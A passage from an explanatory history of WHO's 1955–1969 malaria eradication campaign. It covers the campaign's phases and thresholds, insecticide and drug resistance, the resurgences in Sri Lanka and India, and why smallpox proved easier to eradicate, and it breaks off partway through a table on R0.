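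3. **Consolidation**, until three years have passed without local transmission. General spraying stops. Staff visit homes to look for fevers, take blood, and treat suspected cases before the laboratory reports. They spray only around the remaining pockets of infection. They also have to trace every case to a source other than continuing local transmission, such as travel abroad, a relapse or a blood transfusion.
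4. **Maintenance**, for as long as malaria exists elsewhere. The special malaria service hands over to the ordinary health service, which watches for imported cases. Officials were supposed to weigh how often infected people or mosquitoes might arrive and how easily malaria would then spread, but WHO never gave explicit guidance on how to measure either.

The attack phase had to be short because mosquitoes in Greece had already shown resistance to DDT in 1951. *The World Health Organization's changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019* (Litsios, 2020) describes how Candau, WHO's Director-General, used this to argue for speed. He argued that if the campaign finished quickly and spraying stopped, resistance would come too late to matter. Planners usually expected resistance after three or four years, which was as long as the attack phase, so the timetable left no extra time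 for an area that took longer.

The most important decision was when to stop spraying. The committee based it on the annual parasite incidence, the number of confirmed infections per 1,000 people per year. It first set the limit at 0.5 and later tightened it to 0.1. For a district of 100,000 people, that meant fewer than 50 cases a year and then fewer than 10. National programmes had often overestimated how complete their surveillance was, and outbreaks were common after they stopped spraying at the looser limit.

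A programme can also record few infections because it tests few people. The committee therefore required staff to examine the blood of more than 10 per cent of the population each year. It added that fewer than 5 per cent of the blood slides should be positive, but this was redundant because a programme that examined a tenth of the population and found 0.1 infections per 1,000 inhabitants would have only one positive slide in 1,000.

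### How guidelines became rules

The committee supplied these figures because campaign managers wanted more precise guidance. According to Nájera and colleagues, managers had found its 1956 report too vague in advising programmes to search more intensively for cases once malaria had fallen to "manageable proportions". The committee insisted that each country should also consider the experience and capacity of its own services, but managers quickly treated meeting the figures as enough. An area with 0.09 cases per 1,000 people could then move on to consolidation even if it had no rural clinic capable of noticing the next outbreak.

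The campaign's organisation encouraged this. The committee had wanted to free malaria work from bureaucracy, so it prescribed autonomous national services that would carry out a central plan exactly. Malariologists, who had been field scientists advising governments on local problems, became managers of huge spraying operations. The campaign considered older malariologists' experience unnecessary, or even harmful if they kept adapting the plan to local conditions, and preferred young recruits from WHO's new training centres. The same UNICEF regional director who called control primitive told the agency's board that the experts now knew the exact schedule: a campaign of four or five years, then three years of consolidation.

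Fred Soper, who directed the Pan American Sanitary Bureau and had led the elimination of *Anopheles gambiae* from Brazil, was the model for this style. He had timed everything his staff did there and checked their field visits against a schedule. Litsios retells the story of an explosion at an ammunition dump near Rio de Janeiro when one of Soper's inspectors was supposed to be there. Soper sent condolences and a death benefit to the inspector's widow. When the man came to work the next day, Soper fired him because his survival showed that he had missed the scheduled visit.

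The case for such discipline was that spraying protects a village only if the teams reach nearly every house, and that strict supervision had succeeded in Brazil. Nájera and colleagues severely criticise the campaign's rigidity, but still conclude that outbreaks and other local problems call for a well-organised, disciplined operation. In Brazil, however, Soper had targeted one imported mosquito species in one region, while WHO was asking dozens of countries with different mosquitoes, houses and health services to follow the same instructions.

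### Other measures and research fall away

With DDT available, draining marshes and preventing bites seemed an unnecessary distraction from eradication. Funding reinforced this view, because international money went only to countries that adopted the goal and methods in the expert committee's reports. The United States provided more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, and supporters there also valued the campaign as a weapon in the Cold War. Paul Russell, the Rockefeller Foundation malariologist who defended the eradication proposal at the 1955 Assembly, argued that malaria could predispose a community to "infection with political germs".

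The older methods had often worked well. In the interior of Java, the Indonesian malariologist Raden Soesilo found out when the larvae of the local carrier mosquito peaked in flooded rice fields, and had farmers flush the fields at those times. The share of people with swollen spleens fell from about 90 per cent to less than 5 per cent within a decade. *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019) gives this example and cites a systematic review by Keiser and colleagues, in which environmental methods reduced measures of malaria by 88 per cent on average. But each method required a detailed study of one place and one species, and DDT seemed to need none. Baird dates the abandonment of these methods to about 1950, before the campaign began, but the campaign made it harder to return to them.

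At first the planners also saw no need for drugs, since spraying would stop transmission and the parasites would die out in their hosts. Malagón calls it inhumane to leave sick people untreated for this reason, and also finds the strategy puzzling, because if spraying could remove the mosquitoes in a month, treating everybody during that month should in theory have ended malaria in the village without a wait of years. This overstates what treatment could do, because staff would have had to reach people who carried parasites without feeling ill. Still, the natural lifespan of the parasites was a poor basis for a deadline, since *P. malariae*, a milder species, can persist in a person for decades.

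Social research had little influence either. In 1950 the anthropologist Cora Du Bois, who was working for WHO in South-East Asia, suggested that malaria teams in India would do better as part of broader development work. She reported almost weekly to the regional director, a malariologist, but there is no record that he answered. The campaign later treated local customs as a side issue, although they often led people in remote areas to refuse spraying.

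Laboratory and field research on malaria shrank around the world because people assumed that everything needed for eradication was already known. Fewer scientists trained in a disease that seemed about to disappear. In Mexico, Soper thought that long, detailed studies of mosquitoes would be necessary only if DDT failed, and one Mexican health officer believed that a DDT programme needed no malariologists, engineers or entomologists. Malagón found no published measurements from the Mexican campaign of how many mosquitoes carried the parasite, which would have been the most direct test of whether transmission had stopped. A new six-year plan in 1970 called for many other studies of mosquitoes but still did not include this measurement.

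### Why the campaign left out most of tropical Africa

The global campaign passed over most of sub-Saharan Africa, where about 90 per cent of the world's malaria cases and deaths occurred. In 1955 nobody knew how to stop transmission there, and this was one of the main objections to the whole plan. According to the Roll Back Malaria Partnership's *Eliminating Malaria* (2011), WHO's African regional committee decided that the region could not yet meet the requirements for effective spraying. The committee also saw too little evidence that surveillance would ever be good enough to cope with such intense transmission.

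Both obstacles follow from the design of the phases. In much of tropical Africa, more than three-quarters of young children had swollen spleens, a level malariologists called holoendemic. A 69-fold cut in transmission cannot stop malaria from spreading where R0 is above 69, and the plan excluded places where spraying could not succeed within three or four years. Even where spraying succeeded, workers would then have to visit homes, take blood and trace the remaining cases, in countries with few clinics and fewer laboratories.

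Some doctors had a third reason, which was that people who survive repeated infections in childhood acquire partial immunity and lose it if they go without infection for long. In 1938 D. Bagster Wilson, an English malariologist with long experience in Africa, had argued that doctors in highly malarious areas should take no measures to protect infants, because the survivors would lack an immunity "so valuable an asset in later life". Litsios objects that this disregarded the children who died while acquiring that immunity. The fear that protection would lapse after people had lost their immunity was more reasonable, and it applied most to a campaign that would end on a fixed date.

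At a conference in Kampala in 1950, Macdonald had sided with Soper against making Africa wait and argued for expanding malaria control there. By 1962 WHO accepted that a country needed a working health service before it could complete consolidation, and it started a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build one. But nobody had worked out how much of a health service was enough, and governments expanded their services for financial and political reasons, not to meet the needs of malaria surveillance. WHO also supported pilot projects to interrupt transmission by spraying. In 1969, slightly more than 4 million of the 220 million people in the originally malarious parts of Africa lived in areas where malaria had disappeared.

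### What the campaign achieved

Elsewhere the gains were large. Baird reports that of the 1.8 billion people who lived with malaria in 1955, 700 million, or nearly two in five, were living in areas free of it by 1969. Estimated deaths from malaria worldwide had fallen by 80 per cent. India went from an estimated 75 million cases in 1947 to fewer than 50,000 in 1961, and still had fewer than 350,000 in 1969, although much of this success did not last.

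Counts of the countries freed from malaria vary. The Roll Back Malaria Partnership puts the number at 37 of 143 by 1978, 27 of them in Europe and the Americas. Hay and colleagues give 24, which they attribute only partly to the campaign. The lower number seems to cover only places that WHO certified, because their first and last examples, northern Venezuela in 1961 and Singapore in 1982, match the dates in WHO's register. Nájera and colleagues sort the register by what the places had in common:

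| Group | Places certified between 1961 and 1982 |
|---|---|
| Long history of malaria control | Northern Venezuela, Hungary, Spain, Bulgaria, Taiwan, Cyprus, Poland, Romania, the Netherlands, the United States, Italy, Puerto Rico, Cuba, Portugal, Yugoslavia, Australia |
| Islands with an economy based on tourism | Grenada and Carriacou, St Lucia, Trinidad and Tobago, Dominica, Jamaica, the US Virgin Islands, Mauritius, Réunion |
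| Other | Singapore |

None of these places is on the African mainland. Nájera and colleagues add that none was highly malarious as a whole, though some had pockets of intense transmission. Starting from a lower R0 helped, but so did decades of earlier work. The campaign demanded total coverage and near-perfect execution, and a country with an established malaria service could use the new money and insecticide to provide both. It also had rural health workers and epidemiologists who could take over when the spraying stopped. Countries without such staff set up a separate spraying organisation, which could deliver DDT to houses but did little to build the health service needed later. Hay and colleagues divide the areas that failed into those where spraying never interrupted transmission and those where it did but the health service could not keep up surveillance afterwards.

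It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to malaria's decline in the successful countries. Malaria had been retreating from Europe for decades before DDT, and there was no comparison group of similar countries that kept to ordinary control. China, which did not follow WHO's instructions closely, eventually eliminated malaria from most of its territory through local health services that searched for cases and attacked each remaining pocket of transmission. Its success suggests that the standard plan was not the only way to eliminate the disease.

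Even the starting figures can be unreliable. Mexico was said to have 25,000 malaria deaths and 2.5 million cases a year before the campaign. According to Malagón, most of the deaths were reported by civil servants in small towns, who asked relatives for the cause or invented one. The disease had about 22 popular names, which an expert at the health ministry translated into diagnoses. Officials multiplied the deaths by 100 to get the cases. But when the campaign began examining blood, only 14 per cent of infections were *P. falciparum*, the one species that often kills. Assuming one death per 100 of those infections, Malagón calculates that 2.5 million malaria infections should have caused about 3,500 deaths.

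In Mexico, the evidence that malaria's range shrank is stronger than the evidence that cases fell. After five years of spraying, malaria persisted in only a quarter of its former area. It had almost vanished from the Gulf coast but survived in many places along the Pacific, mostly in poor villages near rivers. When the five-year deadline passed without eradication, demoralised workers grew careless, and malaria could spread again from the places where it had survived.

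### The decision of 1969

By 1967 more and more areas were going back from the consolidation phase to the attack phase, and the World Health Assembly asked for a review of the whole strategy. The review showed that progress had slowed, particularly after 1966. During the review, a large epidemic struck Sri Lanka, which had been a showpiece of the campaign.

On 24 July 1969 the World Health Assembly ended the worldwide campaign by adopting the resolution *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969). The Assembly kept eradication as the ultimate aim, but decided that countries where it did not yet seem feasible should control malaria with the means they had, as "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication". This made control respectable again, after the campaign had taught a generation of officials to despise it.

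As written, the resolution changed the method for some regions and let countries close to elimination carry on. Several did, and were certified in the 1970s. Baird calls the resolution, which came four days after the first moon landing, a "white flag", but this criticism fits better the lack of a plan for keeping the campaign's gains. Baird finds no clear strategy for doing so in WHO's 1970 review of malaria eradication. The planners had prepared for complete success and had no fallback for a country that had cut malaria by 99 per cent but could not eliminate it.

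Baird believes that the local methods of the 1930s could have filled this gap and even enabled a final push to elimination. The evidence that they could have achieved elimination is thin, since an average reduction of 88 per cent is good control but far from elimination. The old methods look much stronger as a fallback, because they needed neither DDT nor large foreign budgets. By 1969, though, few programmes still employed anyone who knew how to use them.

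## Did resistance to insecticides and drugs defeat the malaria campaign?

Resistance to insecticides and drugs did serious damage, especially after 1969, but it does not explain most of malaria's return. Mosquitoes that could survive DDT appeared before the malaria campaign began, and before it ended some parasites could survive chloroquine, the drug doctors relied on to treat malaria. In Sri Lanka, however, whose epidemic helped to end the campaign, cases started to rise when the spraying stopped, and tests four years later showed that DDT still killed the mosquitoes.

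### How spraying selects for resistance

Even before any spraying, a few mosquitoes in a large population carry a gene that lets them survive a dose of DDT that kills the rest. The gene is no help without spraying, so it stays rare. Once teams spray the walls, many ordinary females die before they have laid all their eggs, while the resistant ones keep breeding and pass on the gene. The share of resistant mosquitoes then grows with each generation.

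Suppose that one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, that offspring take after their parents, and that spraying halves the number of offspring an ordinary mosquito leaves. (Ordinary mosquitoes still breed because some females miss the sprayed walls, and males, which do not bite, seldom touch them.) The ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes then doubles every generation.

| Generations of spraying | Resistant mosquitoes for every 10,000 ordinary ones | Share resistant |
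|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 93% |

After five generations, an entomologist who tested 100 mosquitoes would probably not find any resistant ones. After ten, nearly a tenth of the mosquitoes survive contact with the sprayed walls. If about that share avoided the walls by resting outdoors, spraying would cut transmission ninefold rather than 69-fold. By the fourteenth generation, most mosquitoes survive. At ten generations a year, this takes less than two years.

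Resistance can also take much longer to spread, so the planners could not tell when it would come just from knowing that it would. A mosquito has two copies of each gene. If one resistant copy is enough to protect it, resistance passes the halfway mark after about the same 14 generations. If it needs two, resistance starting from the same one in 10,000 takes more than 100 generations, or ten years, to get that far, because nearly all the carriers have only one copy and die like the others.

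In *Modelling the impact of insecticide-based control interventions*, Barbosa, Kay and colleagues (2018) used a more detailed simulation of the mosquito's whole life cycle. They found that even a fairly low degree of resistance can make control fail, and that resistance spreads faster when the insecticide reaches the larvae. Farmers were also using DDT, and many malaria mosquitoes breed in farmland. According to *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control*, experts used to regard farming as a major cause of DDT resistance in these species. Spraying outside a health ministry's control could therefore make its insecticide ineffective.

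### Mosquitoes that avoid the wall

Mosquitoes can also survive spraying by avoiding DDT. A mosquito may rest outdoors after feeding, or it may leave a sprayed wall before picking up a fatal dose, because DDT repels mosquitoes as well as killing them. Such a mosquito may have no resistance at all, and would then die when an entomologist held it against a treated surface. The standard test can therefore show that DDT is fully effective in a village where spraying is failing.

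Resistance and avoidance also need different remedies. A programme can respond to resistance by switching insecticides, but spraying a new chemical on the same walls does nothing about mosquitoes that never rest there. Avoidance is not always a response to spraying, since some species rested outdoors long before it began. A quicker start would not have helped in southern Mexico, where the mosquitoes avoided the insecticide.

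### The record from 1951

Greece began spraying houses in 1946. Within a year houseflies were surviving the spray, and in 1951 DDT began to lose its effect on *Anopheles sacharovi*, a local carrier of malaria. *Physiological Resistance and Development of Resistance in Field Populations* (Schoof, 1970) calls this the first indication of resistance in any malaria mosquito. By 1970 Schoof had counted more than 35 species resistant to DDT or to dieldrin, another long-lasting insecticide, and 14 resistant to both.

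The same species reappeared in the autumn of 1953 on walls in northern Lebanon that teams had sprayed during the previous 18 months. *Pruebas del desarrollo de resistencia al DDT del anofeles sacharovi* (1955) describes tests on females that had rested on these walls for 5 to 15 minutes. Depending on the method, 45 or 60 per cent of them died within two days. In similar tests some months earlier, 83 to 100 per cent had died within one day. The survivors had on average touched more DDT than the mosquitoes that died, so a weak dose could not explain their survival. The investigators thought that selection was probably under way after only two seasons of regular spraying. They also suspected that soot on the walls, which absorbs DDT, had contributed to it.

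Reports that chloroquine had failed to cure patients began to come from Venezuela and Thailand in the late 1950s, and researchers confirmed resistance in 1960. Parasites become resistant in the same way as mosquitoes. The drug kills the susceptible parasites in a patient's blood and leaves the resistant ones for the next mosquito to pick up. Healio's *Malaria over 3 decades* (2017) dates the arrival of resistant *P. falciparum* in Africa to the 1970s.

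According to Nájera and colleagues, the campaign's managers paid little attention to the confirmation of drug resistance because they still expected spraying to stop transmission without much help from drugs. But the consolidation phase depended on finding and treating the last patients, and a patient the drug fails to cure can keep infecting mosquitoes. Malaria's return also contributed to drug resistance. In the 1970s, countries such as Brazil and Indonesia opened their forests to farmers and miners, who caught malaria in huge numbers where the official programme was weak. They bought whatever antimalarial drugs the traders had, which helped resistance spread.

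### The argument for starting before resistance spread

Candau and other advocates of eradication wanted to finish before the resistance found in Greece spread. In his public statement for World Health Day in April 1956, *Destroy Disease Carrying Insects*, Candau admitted that the new insecticides had become of little value against houseflies. But he said they would work against mosquitoes for several years, and that in that time "an all-out campaign can eradicate diseases such as malaria".

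In some Greek districts, a few years of spraying had stopped transmission almost completely. According to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014), planners concluded from the Greek experience that five years would be enough to eliminate malaria and that the risk of resistance would grow after that. India's government reasoned in a similar way when it converted its control programme into an eradication programme in 1958.

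The premise was correct, as Schoof's 35 species show. The argument was also stronger than it may look in hindsight. If DDT was going to stop working anyway, a country that relied on it for permanent control would still have malaria when it did, while a country that eliminated malaria first could stop spraying. About two dozen places did eliminate it, though most started with an advantage.

But the argument also required spraying to stop transmission before mosquitoes became resistant, and nobody knew how long either would take. The first signs of resistance appeared after two seasons in Lebanon and after about five years in Greece. Spraying was supposed to take three or four years, yet in parts of India 12 to 14 years of regular spraying did not stop transmission. A country still needed a working insecticide after the attack phase, because as long as malaria existed abroad it might have to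 spray again, possibly against mosquitoes that its first campaign had selected for resistance.

The advocates also overestimated how suddenly DDT would stop being useful. In India it remained partly effective after resistance had become widespread. Fear of resistance was an argument for speed, but it also led countries to spray less. Sri Lanka cut back its spraying in the early 1950s partly because of reports of resistance in other countries. According to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, the wish to prevent resistance was also a reason it stopped spraying in the 1960s, with far worse results than the earlier cutback. Resistance was a good reason to hurry in countries that could finish quickly, but it did not show that other countries could.

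### Counting the causes of 75 resurgences

*Malaria resurgence*, by Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), is the best-known attempt to separate resistance from other causes. They searched medical databases and WHO's libraries and found 208 reports on 75 resurgences in 61 countries. They counted a resurgence only if malaria rose for more than one season in a place where control measures had previously suppressed it. Two reviewers then recorded every suggested cause of each resurgence.

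| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened malaria programme | 68 | 91% |
| Better conditions for transmission, such as migration, irrigation or warm weather | 44 | 59% |
| Resistance in mosquitoes or parasites | 24 | 32% |

The shares add up to 182 per cent because most resurgences had more than one suggested cause. Shortages of money or supplies were a suggested cause of about half of the 75. Most of the 24 resurgences linked to resistance were also linked to weak programmes. Baird cites the 24 as resurgences that occurred "as a direct result of resistance", but the review found only that somebody had named resistance as one of the causes.

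Cohen and colleagues did not try to check whether the causes suggested in the original reports were correct. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with any in-depth analysis. Of those, 27 concerned weak programmes, 15 better conditions for transmission, and three technical problems such as resistance. National programme staff writing these reports may have been reluctant to blame their own management, which would make the 91 per cent figure for weak programmes too low. On the other hand, some resistance probably went unnoticed, because surveillance was generally poor during resurgences and there was little research.

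The review also counts a small rise in cases the same as an epidemic of millions. It covers resurgences from Spain in 1936, before DDT was available, to Panama in 2001, and only about half of them began in the 1960s and 1970s. The 32 per cent is therefore a rough figure for malaria control in the twentieth century, and the share for the campaign itself could be higher or lower.

Stronger evidence comes from places where spraying ended. A pilot project in Pare-Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, greatly reduced malaria between 1956 and 1959, but within three years of its end malaria was back at its old level. In Garki, Nigeria, the share of people infected rose from under 5 per cent to about 50 per cent after a project stopped. Spraying in Zanzibar had brought the share down from 76 per cent in 1957 to under 5 per cent in 1967, when the president, Sheikh Karume, suspended the programme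 because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 the share was 54 per cent on the main island. The end of control measures is enough to explain these rises, since R returns towards R0 when measures end.

### Sri Lanka: 17 cases, then half a million

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was unusually well suited to eradication. It is an island, and its main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, transmits the disease fairly inefficiently and usually rests indoors after feeding. The postal service could deliver a blood slide from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within a day. Malaria cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 91,990 in 1953.

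The following year the government reduced spraying because there were so few cases. Malaria rose, and the teams quickly went back to work. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* mentions this episode only in passing, but it resembled, on a smaller scale, what happened ten years later.

In 1963 the country recorded 17 cases, 11 of them from abroad. WHO's limit for ending the attack phase was 0.1 cases per 1,000 people, or about 1,000 cases in a population of just over ten million. Karunaweera and colleagues write that spraying stopped in April 1963, except around jungle areas, though other accounts give 1964. New cases appeared within months, and teams resumed spraying only in the affected places. According to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*, the authorities had become complacent and disbanded many of the spraying teams.

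Malaria then spread from 1963 to 1967 without a strong response. Nájera and colleagues point out that the surveillance system failed to react to the clear deterioration. It also made no use of thirty years of knowledge about when epidemics were due, although Sri Lanka had a long history of them. Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*, cite 800 reported cases between July and September 1967, mainly in new farming settlements and development projects. They write that the infection reached Elahera, a gem-mining centre, and Kataragama, a place of pilgrimage, and that the people who had gathered there carried it to the rest of the malarious zone.

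Recorded cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, doubling about every five months. Estimates of total cases in the epidemic range from 500,000 to 1.5 million. Only 58 people are known to have died, because nearly all the infections were *P. vivax*.

Resistance came late in this sequence. The national malaria service tested mosquitoes in 1967 and 1968 and found DDT still effective. At the start of 1969, four centres reported varying degrees of resistance in *A. culicifacies*. *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* nevertheless reports a belief that resistance "contributed in a big way" to the epidemic, and *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* adds that DDT had lost its effect by the time the teams returned.

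The tests could have missed resistant mosquitoes while they were still rare, as in the example of the 100 mosquitoes. But resistance can't have started the epidemic, because malaria began to rise when most houses no longer had fresh DDT on their walls, and resistance doesn't help a mosquito where there is no insecticide. Resistance may have made the epidemic harder to stop. However, *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* reports a marked fall in cases after the government revived its control measures, so they still had considerable effect.

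### The money runs out

The United States, by far the largest contributor to WHO's malaria account, stopped paying into it in 1963, the year Sri Lanka recorded 17 malaria cases and six years before the World Health Assembly formally changed the strategy. WHO's ability to send technical help shrank considerably. Progress slowed after 1966, which fits the view that losing the money harmed the campaign, but we can't tell from this how much harm it did, because the campaign was also reaching more difficult areas by then.

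Direct aid to individual countries came from other budgets, and donors often withdrew it because malaria had become rare, a pattern Cohen and colleagues describe as "out of sight, out of mind". In Thailand, donors phased out their support in 1970, after the share of blood slides with parasites had fallen to 1.7 per cent. Six years later the share was 8 per cent. Swaziland's programme, which WHO funded, shrank from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In the western highlands of Kenya, three rounds of spraying had cut infections to 2 per cent or less when the local government had to start paying for it in 1957. The spraying ended because it cost as much as the district's entire health budget.

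After 1969, UNICEF and other agencies moved their money from malaria to general health programmes. The oil shortages of the 1970s then raised the price of insecticide. Many malaria programmes had too little money left to change their approach, and they kept working in the areas they already protected best, which they justified as preserving past gains.

### India: from 100,000 cases to more than six million

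In India, the effects of shortages and resistance are harder to separate. By 1964 the country had achieved what was then called eradication in 88 per cent of the programme's area, and in 1965 it recorded about 100,000 cases. Much of the DDT had come from the United States. When the American commitment ended, India could not buy or produce enough, and in 1965–1966 its supply was more than 30 per cent short.

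Local outbreaks began in 1965, and the programme could not contain them without DDT. *Malaria resurgence in India* (Sharma and Mehrotra, 1986) reports that large areas then had to go back from consolidation or maintenance to the attack phase. The rural health services were too undeveloped to take over surveillance, so imported cases and relapses led to many new infections. Malaria control in the towns had been left to local authorities, who killed larvae with oil but ran short of both oil and staff, and the disease spread from there into the countryside. In 1976 India recorded 6.47 million cases, about 65 times as many as in 1965.

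In India, unlike in Sri Lanka, resistance came before the resurgence. *A. culicifacies* there was resistant to dieldrin by 1958 and to DDT by 1959. Sharma and Mehrotra still conclude that the outbreaks preceded "the true problem of insecticide resistance". They have good evidence, because malaria also came back in towns that had not relied on insecticides and in regions without resistant mosquitoes. They also reject intensive farming as the cause, because the resurgence began before high-yielding crops arrived and was unrelated to where farmers grew cotton or rice.

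Their evidence bears more on how the resurgence began than on how large it became. India introduced malathion, a substitute for DDT, in some areas in 1969, and by 1973 *A. culicifacies* was resistant to it too. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* lists growing resistance among the causes of the 1976 peak, along with urbanisation, migration and failures of funding and management. A strong La Niña, a periodic shift in Pacific weather, also contributed to the epidemics of 1975–1976. Most plausibly, a lack of DDT and weak surveillance let malaria return, and resistance then helped make the epidemic so large.

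### Where resistance did decide the outcome

Resistance did the most harm to programmes already short of money. In Nicaragua, mosquitoes became resistant to both DDT and dieldrin. The eradication programme failed in 1960 because it could not afford an alternative, and malaria returned to its original level. Afghanistan's programme was already working badly when DDT resistance appeared in the early 1970s. Cases rose from under 20,000 in 1970 to 127,000 in 1976, despite Soviet funding.

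One reason is that DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, and the alternatives cost more. In Down To Earth's *Rising trend*, an Indian expert puts the cost at 4.5 to 5 million rupees for DDT and 35 million for malathion, at least seven times as much. A programme that switched from DDT without a larger budget could protect far fewer houses, and a later reviewer might attribute the result to resistance, lack of funds or both.

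Resistance explains Sri Lanka's second large epidemic much better than its first. By 1974 all the country's malaria mosquitoes showed resistance to DDT, and in 1975 there were 400,700 cases. This time spraying was under way but failing. The government brought in malathion where malaria was worst, and by 1977 had replaced DDT altogether.

Resistance also affected the 1969 decision. Baird thinks the declining effectiveness of DDT and chloroquine, with little to replace them after years of neglected research, "surely discouraged" the campaign's planners and funders. This judgement about their state of mind is hard to test, but it would explain how resistance could influence the decision even though many earlier setbacks had other causes.

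Resistance was also a convenient explanation for failure. When malaria rose again in Sri Lanka between 1982 and 1984, with 275,000 reported cases, officials first suspected that the mosquitoes had become resistant to malathion. Some had, but the malaria service itself investigated and concluded that poor spraying was mostly to blame.

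## Why could smallpox be eradicated when malaria could not?

People who caught smallpox fell visibly ill, were infectious for a short time, and then either died or became immune. One successful vaccination protected a person for years. People with malaria often feel well, may carry parasites for months or years, and can catch the disease again. Spraying and drugs must be repeated to keep protecting them. In much of tropical Africa, malaria also spread far more intensely than smallpox did anywhere. These differences largely explain why only smallpox was eradicated. Management affected the outcome mainly in places such as Sri Lanka, where the biology allowed success.

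### The two diseases compared

Breman, de Quadros and colleagues, several of whom had led the work against smallpox, compared smallpox, polio, measles and malaria in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* (2011). The table combines their comparison with the features that, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, made smallpox easier to eradicate.

| Feature | Smallpox | Malaria |
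|---|---|---|
| Other hosts | None | Mosquitoes carry it between people; one of five species lives mainly in monkeys |
| Long-term carriers | None | Common |
| Visible signs | A characteristic rash | Fever, as in many other illnesses |
| Infection without symptoms | Rare, and not infectious | Common, and infectious |
| Immunity after one infection | Practically lifelong | Slight |
| How often a programme must reach people | Once in several years | Every few weeks or months |
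| Did the agent or its carrier evolve around the intervention? | No | Yes, both did |

Malaria was harder to eradicate than smallpox partly because mosquitoes carry it. Keeping a smallpox patient at home with a vaccinated carer stopped the virus from reaching new people, but a malaria patient at home can infect any mosquito that gets in, which can then infect other people. Animal hosts explain little of the difference, since four of the five malaria species that infect people have no other vertebrate host. The exception, *P. knowlesi*, mainly infects other primates, and Breman and colleagues fear it may become more common in people as *P. falciparum* disappears. Staff of the smallpox programme had a similar worry about monkeypox, which looks like smallpox in people, until researchers in Africa found that it spread poorly from person to person.

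The smallpox rash appeared early enough to be useful. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, worked backwards from records of who had infected whom. They estimate that less than 3 per cent of transmission happened before the patient had a fever, 21 per cent in the first three days of fever, before the rash, and 62 per cent in the three days after that. If each patient would otherwise infect six people, perfect isolation from the moment the rash appears reduces this to

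6 × (0.027 + 0.211) ≈ 1.4.

With isolation, immunity in 30 per cent of the population is enough to bring R below 1, compared with 83 per cent without it. Real teams were slower to find an outbreak, but once they had arrived and were watching the contacts, they could isolate the next patients before their most infectious days.

A malaria team cannot do this, because many infectious people have no fever to report. Researchers who tested the same villagers' blood every ten weeks in a Nigerian district found that parasites stayed detectable for about 600 days at a time in children aged one to four, and for about 50 days in people over 44. *P. vivax* is even harder to find, because its dormant forms in the liver survive the usual treatment for an attack. In 2011 primaquine was the only drug that killed these forms, and it can destroy red blood cells in people with a common inherited enzyme deficiency.

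In a Venezuelan campaign of 1957–1958, health workers gave about 112,000 people a weekly dose of the antimalarial pyrimethamine for 24 weeks, while other teams sprayed houses. According to *Review of Mass Drug Administration for Malaria and Its Operational Challenges*, the share of people with parasites in their blood fell to zero. Then the liver infections relapsed, and transmission resumed.

Each case of smallpox also left one fewer person for the virus to infect, whereas immunity to malaria builds up only through repeated infections. According to *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022), people usually gain protection first against severe disease, then against ordinary attacks, and last, and rarely completely, against infection itself. An adult in a village where malaria is very common may therefore rarely fall ill but still infect mosquitoes.

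Small failures add up in malaria control because spraying has to be repeated. Suppose that a team reaches 90 per cent of households on each visit and misses the rest at random. After two rounds of smallpox vaccination, it has missed only 1 per cent of households both times, because the second round reaches most of those the first one missed. But if it has to spray every house against malaria twice a year for four years, each round will miss some houses that earlier rounds reached. Over the four years it will miss 57 per cent of houses at least once, and mosquitoes can feed and rest safely in a missed house until the next round.

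No smallpox strain is known to have developed resistance to the vaccine in more than 175 years of vaccination. Mosquitoes developed resistance to DDT within a few years, and malaria parasites later developed resistance to chloroquine. One likely reason for the difference is that the vaccine provoked an immune response against many parts of the virus at once, while a single genetic change can be enough to protect a mosquito from an insecticide.

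### How much more intensely malaria spreads

For smallpox, Nishiura and colleagues cite R0 estimates of 3.5 to 6.0, based on the long-term pattern of epidemics, and a later estimate of 6.9 that allows for people who were already immune. They reject some estimates only slightly above 1 because the models used left out existing immunity.

Malaria's R0 varies too much between populations to give a comparable single range. *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* (Smith, McKenzie and colleagues, 2007) estimated R0 for 121 African populations, with values from about 1 to more than 3,000. The median was 115, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 30 and 815.

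Hardly anybody can observe R0 directly where malaria is always present, so they calculated it from two things that field surveys often measure. One is *E*, the number of infectious bites a person receives in a year, and the other is *X*, the share of people with parasites in their blood. Dividing *E* by *X* gives the number of infectious bites per year that can be traced back to each infected person. Multiplying this by the chance that a bite causes an infection (*b*) and by the length of an infection (1/*r*) gives the number of new infections. With two corrections, the formula is

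R0 = (1 + *α*) × (*b*/*r*) × *E* × (1 + *cSX*)/*X*.

The formula includes *α*, which measures how unevenly mosquitoes bite, because uneven biting raises R0. The last bracket allows for bites by mosquitoes that are already infected, where *c* is the chance that an infected person infects a mosquito and *S* is the number of times a mosquito bites people in its life.

Suppose people in a village each receive an average of 100 infectious bites a year, and 60 per cent of the villagers are infected. Smith and colleagues put the average time a person is infected per infectious bite (*b*/*r*) at about 170 days, or 0.47 years. They put the chance that a mosquito picks up the infection when it bites an infected person (*c*) at 0.5, and the average number of times a mosquito bites people in its life (*S*) at 1. With these values, R0 is about 100 if everybody is bitten equally, and higher if some people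 are bitten more than others.

The share of people that a programme must protect follows from the threshold 1 − 1/R0.

| | R0 | Share to protect | Share it can miss |
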